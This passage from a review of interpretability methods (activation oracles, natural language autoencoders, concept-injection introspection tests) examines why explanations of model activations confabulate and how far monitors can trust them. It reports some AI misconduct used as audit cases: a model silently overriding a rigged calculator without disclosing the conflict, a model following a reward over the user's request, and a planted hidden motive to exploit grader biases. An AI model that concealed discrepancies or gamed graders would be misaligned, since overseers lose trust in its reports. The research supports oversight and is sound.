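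The oracles did best on tasks close to their training, and when the activations carried a strong and unusual signal. Predicting the tokens just before a given point in Qwen's reasoning resembles most of the training data. On this task, the oracle scored 0.45 for overlap with the real text, while a language model that saw only the text at that point scored 0.20. On predicting the tokens just after that point, the oracle scored 0.38 and the language model scored 0.30.

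Multiple choice also helped. At points where Qwen backtracked, the researchers offered four plausible descriptions of what was happening, such as "Genuinely uncertain between two conflicting results". The oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point. There were 15 questions, so the lead is about three answers.

The most striking success involved steering Qwen with a vector for pirates. Steering means adding a vector for a concept to a model's activations to change its behaviour. At a strength of 0.15, Qwen's text was nearly identical to its normal output, and a language model that read it detected no change, but the oracle described Qwen as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". At 0.5, Qwen talked like a pirate. At 1.0, Qwen produced only a string of 4s, and the oracle returned empty responses.

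This result covers only one concept, but it may help explain why earlier tests went better. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may add a strong, constant bias to its activations, much as steering does. If so, accuracy on secret-word tasks will overstate how well an oracle reads an ordinary model, whose uncertainty and plans affect its activations less strongly.

### Why training teaches an oracle to guess

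In supervised training, the oracle sees a question $q$, an activation $a$ and a reference answer $y$, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the reference answer more probable. The quantity that training minimises is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid q, a)\right]$$

This average is lowest when the oracle's probabilities match how often each answer is correct, given that question and that activation. If the activation contains no information about the answer, the oracle does best by matching how often each answer to that question appears in its training data. If "I cannot tell" is never a reference answer, its ideal probability is zero, however little information the activation contains. An oracle without enough information then assigns a low probability to each of many answers, but the reader sees only one of them.

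Whether that one answer is vague or invented depends partly on the question. Suppose the reference answer to "What is the model uncertain about?" is a stock phrase such as "its calculations" in 20% of the training examples, and one of 40 equally common specific reasons in the other 80%. If the oracle can learn nothing from the activation, it should give the stock phrase a probability of 20% and each specific reason 2%. An oracle that writes the most probable answer will then write the stock phrase. If the activation narrows the specific reasons to two, each gets 40%, and the oracle will name one of them without indicating that the other was just as likely.

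When a question has no stock answer, as many don't, an activation oracle may make up a specific one. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several explainers on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. Each summary gave the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one key finding, and the explainers received the activation at the last token. An activation oracle trained on questions and answers about other short texts got the patient's sex right 99% of the time and the age to within two years 33% of the time. It got the name right 1% of the time and gave a wrong name the other 99%. It also answered nearly 100% of the time in the paper's main comparison. A doctor could not tell from a reply that the sex was reliable and the name was made up.

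Zhao and colleagues compared this with their own method, in which one model first rebuilds the text from the activation without seeing any question, and a second model answers from the rebuilt text. This method gave wrong names only 6% to 10% of the time. It was no better at recovering the real names, which it did in at most 3% of cases, but it usually left the name out instead of inventing one. Explainers therefore seem to invent names largely because they are asked for them.

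The rest of the invention comes from how the oracle generates text. Each token it writes depends on the tokens before it as well as on the activation. After "the number of eggs laid by the", a word for a bird is likely, whatever the activation contains. If this account is right, a stronger signal from the activation should reduce invention, and two results from Bauer and colleagues are consistent with that. Hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of token positions from which they supplied activations. Adding the activations at double strength also raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 79% to 85%.

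Bauer and colleagues suspect that the training questions about system prompts make the problem worse by directly rewarding guesses. If an activation contains no trace of the assistant's tone, an oracle trained to answer "formal and professional" learns what such answers usually look like without learning anything about reading activations.

### Is a vague answer a refusal in disguise?

Arguably, the oracle already abstains about half the time, though awkwardly. In the example with 40 reasons, it writes the stock phrase "The model is uncertain about its calculations" exactly when the activation favours no particular reason. An experienced auditor might learn to treat that phrase as "no reading".

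But if vague answers count as refusals, oracles often refuse when they could have picked the right answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 candidate words. Most were words like "secret", "password" or "yes", often taken from the question, or were blank. When the oracles had to choose among the 20 words in these same cases, they picked the right one 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

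Torrielli and colleagues attribute vague answers to competition between possible answers. A generic word that fits every case can have a higher probability than the right word, even when the right word is well ahead of the other 19. A vague answer therefore does not mean that the oracle found nothing, and an auditor who read it as a refusal would give up on many activations that the oracle could have read.

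Unlike a refusal, a vague answer is also a claim about the target model. "The model is uncertain about its calculations" implies that the model is in doubt, and an auditor looking for signs of doubt would count it. The two are easy to confuse. Jakkli and colleagues told the oracle, "If no, say not sure", so "not sure" had to cover both a confident no and a failure to read the activation. One of the oracle's replies was "The assistant is not sure if it is missing any information". This may echo the instruction, but as written it attributes the uncertainty to the target.

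Explicit refusals are also much easier to work with because software can count them, which lets researchers calculate how often the oracle answers and how often those answers are wrong. Counting vague answers requires a judge, and the judges are unreliable. Even an empty reply is better than a vague one, since nobody will mistake it for a finding. One of the oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested gave empty replies 14% of the time.

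An explainer need not always be specific. For a sentence saying that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002, Zhao and colleagues count "an award ceremony was held" as too generic. But that answer is true and rules out most other texts, and if the activation holds no more than that, it is the best available answer. By contrast, "the model is uncertain about its calculations" rules out almost nothing when the target is doing maths. A simple way to tell a general answer from an empty one is to ask the same question about activations from unrelated texts. If the explainer keeps giving the same answer, that answer is worthless even if it is true.

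Penalising vagueness on its own would probably be a mistake, because an oracle can avoid the penalty by inventing details. When Bauer and colleagues switched to training questions that called for more specific claims, measured hallucination initially rose, which they attributed to false claims being easier to detect when they are specific. A better answer to a question about Reiner's evening would give only the general claim that the text is about an award ceremony, and add that the activation does not show who hosted it or when.

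## False claims in explanations trained by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes no question that could lead it towards an answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count as an advantage. An activation oracle asked whether the target model thinks the user is Russian can guess from the question, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. Yet most of the names, numbers and quotations in NLA explanations are wrong, and training rewards good reconstruction without checking the facts.

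### How NLA training works

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt is a request to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where an ordinary token's vector would go. The reconstructor has only the layers up to and including the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a small learned step converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

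An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from the middle of the network in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a round of supervised training, called a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each text and summarizes the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One text, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary includes the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the word "Joseon". The verbalizer learns to write such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

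Claude sees the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about the target. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases into the explanations.

The main stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. For each activation $h$, the verbalizer writes several descriptions. The reconstructor $R$ turns each description $z$ into an estimate $R(z)$, and the reward rises as the estimate gets closer to $h$:

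$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The software scales all the vectors to the same length first, so only direction counts. With vectors of length one, the reward equals $-2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the estimate. As Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues note in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles and −4 for one pointing the opposite way. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time, by ordinary supervised learning, to reduce the average error

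$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Training also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. This helps keep the explanations readable. In early runs without a warm start, some explanations turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

Researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

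$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An NLA that always returned this average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have 1. If always returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs for three Claude models.

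### Why a false sentence can raise the score

These formulas don't include the source text, so a false description gets the same score as a true one that leads to the same vector.

A false description can even receive a higher reward than a true one. Suppose a text is about a man called Mike, and the activation encodes a common English man's name but not which one. The verbalizer could write "a man", which is true, or "James", which is false. If texts about James produce activations much like those for texts about Mike, "James" may lead to a better estimate of the activation. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 for "James" and 0.8 for "a man", the rewards are −0.2 and −0.4, so training makes "James" more likely.

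Something like this may explain an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the last two are close enough to "Grizzell" to suggest that the verbalizer had picked up part of the spelling.

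Lek and colleagues also show that a true but incomplete statement can earn nothing. The reconstructor has to commit to a single vector. For a given description $z$, its best choice is the direction of $\mu(z)$, the average of all the activations that the verbalizer would describe that way. The lowest expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

The expected reconstruction error is small only when the activations that fit a description lie close together. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no description. An explainer that abstains when it should would often have to make statements like this, which narrow the possibilities without settling on one.

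Lek and colleagues built Flow-NLA to reward such statements. Its reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps because it rules out vertical directions that the noisy copy leaves open. Compared with ordinary training, the share of claims that the source text contradicts or does not support fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Most claims still failed this test, which is unsurprising because the new reward still measures only how well a description predicts the activation.

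In the template stories, where every fact is known, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed "private codes" in all five runs with standard training. These codes are false words that the reconstruction depended on. One of them filled in a detail that the target had not yet read. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor trained separately from the pair, the rate of dependence on coded words fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but the reconstruction still depended on true statements.

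It is less clear whether large NLAs do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' explanations, shuffled the bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only a little. This is good evidence that the exact phrasing doesn't contain a hidden code. But paraphrases and translations normally keep names and numbers, so the tests would probably miss a false name that works as a pointer.

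Someone overseeing a model has to tell a true explanation of an activation from a false one, but NLA training never compares two explanations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor of a released NLA to choose between explanations, picking whichever produced the vector closer to the original activation. This method selected the correct explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was a copy of the correct explanation with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it selected the correct one 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

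The experiment behind this second result assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true, but many of the original claims were probably false. Some comparisons may therefore have compared two false claims, leaving no right answer for even a perfect judge to pick. The result still shows that changing a single claim hardly affects the reconstruction score.

### A warm start on false summaries

In a study of initialisation that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the summaries used for the warm start. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for one NLA. For the other, the researchers told Claude to write nonsense that was related to the text but entirely false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

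After the warm start, the reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 with the false summaries, compared with 0.61 with the ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap, and the finished false-summary and ordinary NLAs reached 0.68 and 0.70, respectively. Another Claude model judged the claims that the finished NLAs made about 1,000 new texts. It found 99.3% of the claims from the NLA that started on false summaries implausible, compared with 92.4% of those from the ordinary NLA.

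Training raised the share of plausible claims from 0.08% to only 0.7% for the first NLA, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% for the ordinary NLA.

The researchers suggest two reasons why almost entirely false explanations could produce such good reconstructions. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything false, and the activation at that point depends heavily on the last word. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern. For example, a false statement about where a craft came from still goes with texts about crafts, and the reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which texts.

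The study rules out using FVE to decide whether to trust an explanation, because any threshold low enough to accept the ordinary NLA by a reasonable margin would also have accepted the other NLA. It does not show that arbitrary nonsense would work equally well, since the false summaries stayed close to the topic. It also used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup for that model.

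### No place for "nothing to report"

An NLA's explanations also have a fixed format. The prompt calls for four or five snippets of text, and the warm-start summaries all follow that pattern. The verbalizer therefore writes four or five snippets for every activation, whether it comes from a key step in an argument or from a comma.

The summaries contain no examples of a failed reading, because Claude always saw the text. Its instructions encouraged words like "often" and "typically" to express uncertainty about what would come next in the text. The finished NLAs hedge in the same way. When an explanation of the couplet about the rabbit says "likely humorous reveal", "likely" refers to the rest of the poem, not to how clearly the verbalizer could read the activation.

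Another experiment from the initialisation study suggests that an NLA would not keep such a warning if it were a standard disclaimer. The researchers added one sentence to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with that sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about which activation to reconstruct.

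Training would presumably also remove "The rest is unclear" if it ended every explanation. A warning that appeared with only some activations might survive, since its presence would help to identify them. But space is limited, and an invented detail such as "James" usually narrows down an activation more than "a name I cannot read". Unless training also rewards being right, it will tend to favor the invented detail.

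### How often the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analysed false claims in the explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. They ran the NLA on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records. They then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the claims that could be checked against the text, sort them by specificity, and judge whether the text supported them.

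The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records". It supported about 28% of claims that named an entity, such as a Korean king, and about 24% of claims about details, such as quotations. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. In one case the NLA said the passage mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, but the judge found no such source in it. A claim can therefore be close to the truth and still count as false. Other false claims had no obvious connection to the text. For the couplet about the rabbit, the NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the prompt did not contain.

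The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage confabulation, though they had some reason to expect the rate to fall. However, Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three smaller open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, by up to 11 percentage points. Plausible claims also became rarer in the initialisation study.

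The difference could come from the models, the amount of training or the judges. Lek and colleagues found that 76% to 93% of claims from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models were unsupported or contradicted. Their measure is strict, because it counts even a correct prediction of how the text continues as unsupported unless the earlier text implies it. Better reconstruction does not necessarily mean that more claims are true. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of about 0.61, below the 0.70 of the ordinary NLA in the initialisation study, but far more of its claims were true.

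An explanation full of false claims can still be informative. Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the explanation and ten possible continuations of the source text. With explanations from the released NLAs, the model picked the correct continuation 97% to 99% of the time. If an NLA declined to explain an activation whenever it was likely to get a detail wrong, it would withhold much useful information about themes. It would be better to decide separately for each claim whether to decline.

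### Two ways to check single claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two signals that could help separate true claims from false ones. To test the first, repetition, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Repeated claims were more likely to be true, and the researchers now give more weight to a specific claim when it recurs.

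Keeping only the claims that recur across neighbouring activations takes a lot of computation, because the NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation. It can also keep false claims and discard true ones, since neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same misreading can recur, while some true findings may appear only once. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that it was registering the discrepancy there and had not planned to deceive. A filter that kept only repeated claims would have removed those references, though they may have been accurate.

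The other signal is how much the reconstruction worsens when a claim is deleted, which should happen if the claim reflects something in the activation. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. But the differences were noisy within any one text, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

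Dingeto found it weaker still on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing 1,517 specific claims one at a time with false alternatives made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, an auditor who used this test to decide which claims to keep would discard nearly all of them.

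### Swapping the names and rewarding the right ones

A researcher working alone on an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B got a seemingly opposite result by changing many words at once. About 90% of the specific claims in the NLA's explanations had no support in the text. The researcher rewrote 400 explanations in two ways. One version replaced the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind, and the other kept these but changed the topics and styles. The first lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average and the second by 0.072. The gap was larger on NLAs released by Anthropic, where the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

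The researcher concludes that the reconstructor relies mainly on the specifics, even though most of them are false. This fits the example of Mike and James. But replacing a name can also change the topic. In one explanation, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" became "Austin", and the FVE fell by 0.89. The first replacement turns a passage about maps into one about payments, so part of the drop may come from the change of topic. This may also help explain why Dingeto's single changes, which left the rest of the explanation in place, had so little effect.

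The same researcher then added a fact-checking term to the reward, equal to the share of names, numbers and similar items in the explanation that also appear in the source text. If an explanation mentions "Jake" and "17" and only "Jake" appears in the text, the score is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and the FVE rose slightly from 0.413 to 0.419. A panel of ten language-model judges preferred the new explanations 84% of the time.

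This result is promising, but it comes from one person and one model, and the check only looks for exact matches. "Jake wrote the letter" gets full credit if the text mentions Jake receiving it, and "seventeen" gets none if the text says "17". The score can also rise if the verbalizer names fewer things. That would be welcome here as a crude form of abstention, but you can't tell from the score alone whether it happened.

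The larger worry is that such a reward could discourage the claims that auditors care about most. Lek and colleagues point out that supervision from the source text would bias explanations away from what one can learn only from the activation. For example, an NLA would lose fact-checking score for correctly naming the hidden word in the secret-word task. Enough of this training could make an NLA's explanations more accurate descriptions of the text, which the auditor already has.

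### Claims about the text and claims about the model

Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of truth that an explanation might convey: truths about the input, such as that the user asked about trademarks; truths about what the activation itself settles; and truths about the target's whole computation, including what it plans or intends. Only claims about the input can be checked by reading the transcript, and all the error rates above are for such claims.

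Anthropic acknowledges that the same fault could extend to claims about the model's reasoning. Does the error rate carry over as well?

Claims about the target's reasoning are probably less reliable than claims about the text. The verbalizer learned to make them from summaries in which Claude imagined what a model would be attending to, without access to the activation. Claude could read the text, so it could at least get facts about the text right. Also, words can't always describe the target's internal state well.

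On the other hand, claims about reasoning are often broad. "The model suspects a test" is more like a theme than a quotation, and themes were right far more often than details. But this comparison could make claims about reasoning seem more reliable than they are. A broad claim about a text is usually right because the topic affects a large part of the activation, whereas a model's suspicion may affect only a small part.

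The rates also fail to carry over because a claim that is false of the text can still be true of the model. Neither the Russian speaker nor the planned rhyme "rabbit" was in the text that Opus 4.6 had read, yet further checks supported both findings. A judge who compares explanations only with the preceding text may count such claims as confabulations, even though they may be the most useful part of the explanation in an audit.

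Checking a claim about the model therefore requires evidence from outside the explanation and the text. In the rigged calculator case, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had then used that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. In another test, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model as they had with the rabbit couplet, it gave odd numbers more often. This supports the claim that the model was representing the reward, but Šekrst and Geld object that it does not show a belief. The added vector may simply act like an instruction that even numbers are penalised.

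Researchers can also plant a motive in a model, so that they know what an explanation should reveal. Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known biases in the automated graders that score models in training. Auditing agents with an NLA discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. So some claims about hidden motives are true and useful. But these figures measure how often audits succeeded, not how many false motives appeared in the NLA's explanations.

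The same experiment shows that an auditor can infer little from what an explanation leaves out. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the biases but never the graders. These explanations were as long and fluent as any others, and nothing in them indicated that the motive might be readable at another layer.

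## How models confabulate about their own states

An auditor can also ask a model directly what it is representing. This takes no second network, and the model can draw on all of its activations, whereas an explainer gets only those that a researcher recorded. But the model, like an explainer, writes its answer one likely token at a time, and its training data are full of people describing their thoughts. It can therefore produce a convincing account of its internal state that has no connection with that state. Psychologists found decades ago that people do this too, and research on language models has borrowed from their work.

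### How people explain their choices

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had played a part, nearly everyone denied it, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

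Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often explain a choice using a general theory of what would lead someone to make it, rather than any memory of how they made it. Sometimes the theory is right, and the explanation is then right by luck. The trained explainer that Li and colleagues tested did much the same when it guessed people's countries from their names.

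People can also report an opinion without noticing that it has changed. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson discuss, people wrote essays against their own views and then moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they have not identified what introspection is supposed to tell us about. A shopper might, for instance, report correctly that one pair seemed softer and be wrong only about why. Šekrst and Geld draw a similar distinction for explainers, between which state is present and what that state does.

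Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three trials used a card trick to replace it with the rejected one. Participants reported only 13% of these swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70% remained undetected after the experiment, and some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

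In choice blindness, people invent reasons for a choice they did not make. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that earlier comparisons found no significant difference in certainty, specificity or emotion between reasons for swapped faces and reasons for real choices. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people covertly detect some of the swaps they don't mention.

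### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Researchers usually can't check a model's account of its own state because they don't know what that state was. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by creating the state. The method, concept injection, is to steer the model with the vector for a known concept and then ask whether it notices anything.

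To get the vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey sent the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation just before the reply. Subtracting the average activation for other words leaves what is particular to bread:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}$$

In the test, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, the software replaces each activation $h$ at one layer with

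$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection before it mentions the concept. Without the last condition, a model could write "bread" because the vector pushes it to, read the word back and work out what had happened.

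Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 words. The two most capable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a "yes" in this test was strong evidence of an injection. Injecting the vectors during unrelated questions with the answer "no" did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often, so the vectors were not simply making it agreeable.

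The model failed to detect most injections. When Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected the model's wording even though the model denied detecting it. Stronger injections tended to make the model ramble about the concept or write garbled text.

Even if a model correctly identifies an injected concept, researchers can check only two of its claims, that there was an injection and what it was about. When Lindsey injected a vector derived from the word "constellations", the model wrote that it was aware of Orion and the Big Dipper and that the thought felt artificially placed. Nothing in the experiment shows that the vector contained Orion or the Big Dipper, or that anything felt artificial. Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments.

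Opus 4.1 claimed to detect injected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but only when the vectors were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. It then named a subject for the thought, such as "mirror", "home" or "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model confabulated these subjects, although the detection may be genuine.

### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that detection generally works this way. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither reported one in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Both named the right concept far less often, in at most 14% of cases for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

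Qwen said "apple" in 3,542 (75%) of the 4,733 cases where it named a specific wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. It was not among the 821 concepts, so it was never the right answer. Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. When the models could not identify the concept, they seem to have defaulted to a typical noun, as the oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested defaulted to the number 10.

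This alone does not show that detection ignores content, because a model that recognised some concepts perfectly and others not at all would also guess "apple" for the ones it missed. But partial recognition should produce near misses, such as "cake" for "bread", and Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the wrong guesses and the injected concepts. They ran three further experiments to separate detection from identification.

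The first test made the model appear to have said the injected word earlier in the conversation. This raised correct identification by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11. The second test stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so that it no longer pushed the model towards the word during the reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. In the third test, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones appeared 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

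Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual and only then finds a word for it. If the injection continues long enough, it may push the model into saying the right word. On this account, the model is not reading its internal state even when it gives the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people get a real signal that something has happened and come up with an explanation afterwards.

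### False alarms and the wording of the question

Clean results in control trials depend on the model and the question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes", both to "Did you detect an injected thought?" and to questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The shift was the same for both, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so apparent detection in this model was entirely a bias towards "yes".

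Lederman and Mahowald checked for such a bias and found little of it on plain factual questions, but more on questions that resembled the real one. At one setting where Qwen seemed to detect injections well, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" to the real question more often than to any of these, so some detection remains after subtracting the bias, but less than the raw rate.

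A better test uses questions that a model can't get right just by being biased towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the concept was injected in an early layer. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) shows that small models can also learn this skill from examples.

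Locating an injection may not require much self-knowledge, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B. At the best setting, the fully trained base model found the altered sentence 90% of the time, and a linear probe found it 99% of the time. But a probe also found it 37% of the time in a network with random, untrained weights, where guessing would give 11%. The network's architecture alone carries some information about the injection forward, and the model only has to learn to use it. Success at this task therefore does not show that a model could report on its reasoning.

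False-alarm rates can also depend on trivial details of format. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten marked tokens had been altered by an injection, with "none" as an option. In runs with no injection, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly named a token 3% of the time when the tokens were marked with letters in alphabetical order, and 87% of the time when they were marked with shuffled digits. A false-alarm rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the rate with another.

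### Unusual, or altered from inside?

A model might give the right answer because its state is unusual, even if it can't tell that the cause was internal. Lindsey's main experiment can't distinguish this from detecting an internal cause, because the model's state is unusual in exactly the trials with an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two explanations with a third kind of trial, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and nothing is injected.

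Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did well on the original test but also frequently classed these new trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added an option for manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably tell it apart from injection. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' reports are therefore better evidence that something is unusual than that someone has altered the models' activations.

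Lindsey reports some counterevidence. In another experiment, the model read a sentence while a vector for an unrelated word acted on the same tokens. When asked about their thoughts, all the Claude models named the word at rates well above chance, and they still copied the sentence correctly, so they had not simply mistaken the injection for text. But the experiment did not test whether they could tell where an unusual state had come from, so it does not answer Singh and colleagues directly.

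Singh and colleagues also require stronger evidence of introspection, namely that the model represents facts about its own representations. They note that a simple rule, such as printing "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length, could pass the detection test without this. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change does count as introspective access if the report depends on the change, is produced by an internal route, and is not a direct translation of the change into words. An auditor does not need to settle this dispute, because a detector that works by a simple rule is still useful, provided that nobody takes its "yes" as a sign that the model's explanation is sound.

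### What produces the default "no"

Activation oracles nearly always report something, while the models in these experiments mostly report nothing. That default also comes from training. Macar, Yang and colleagues traced it through Gemma-3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) and found a group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, that push the model towards "No". The gates are most active when there is no injection. An injected vector activates many features just after the layer where it enters, and these "evidence carriers" reduce the gates' activity. If they reduce it enough, the model says "Yes".

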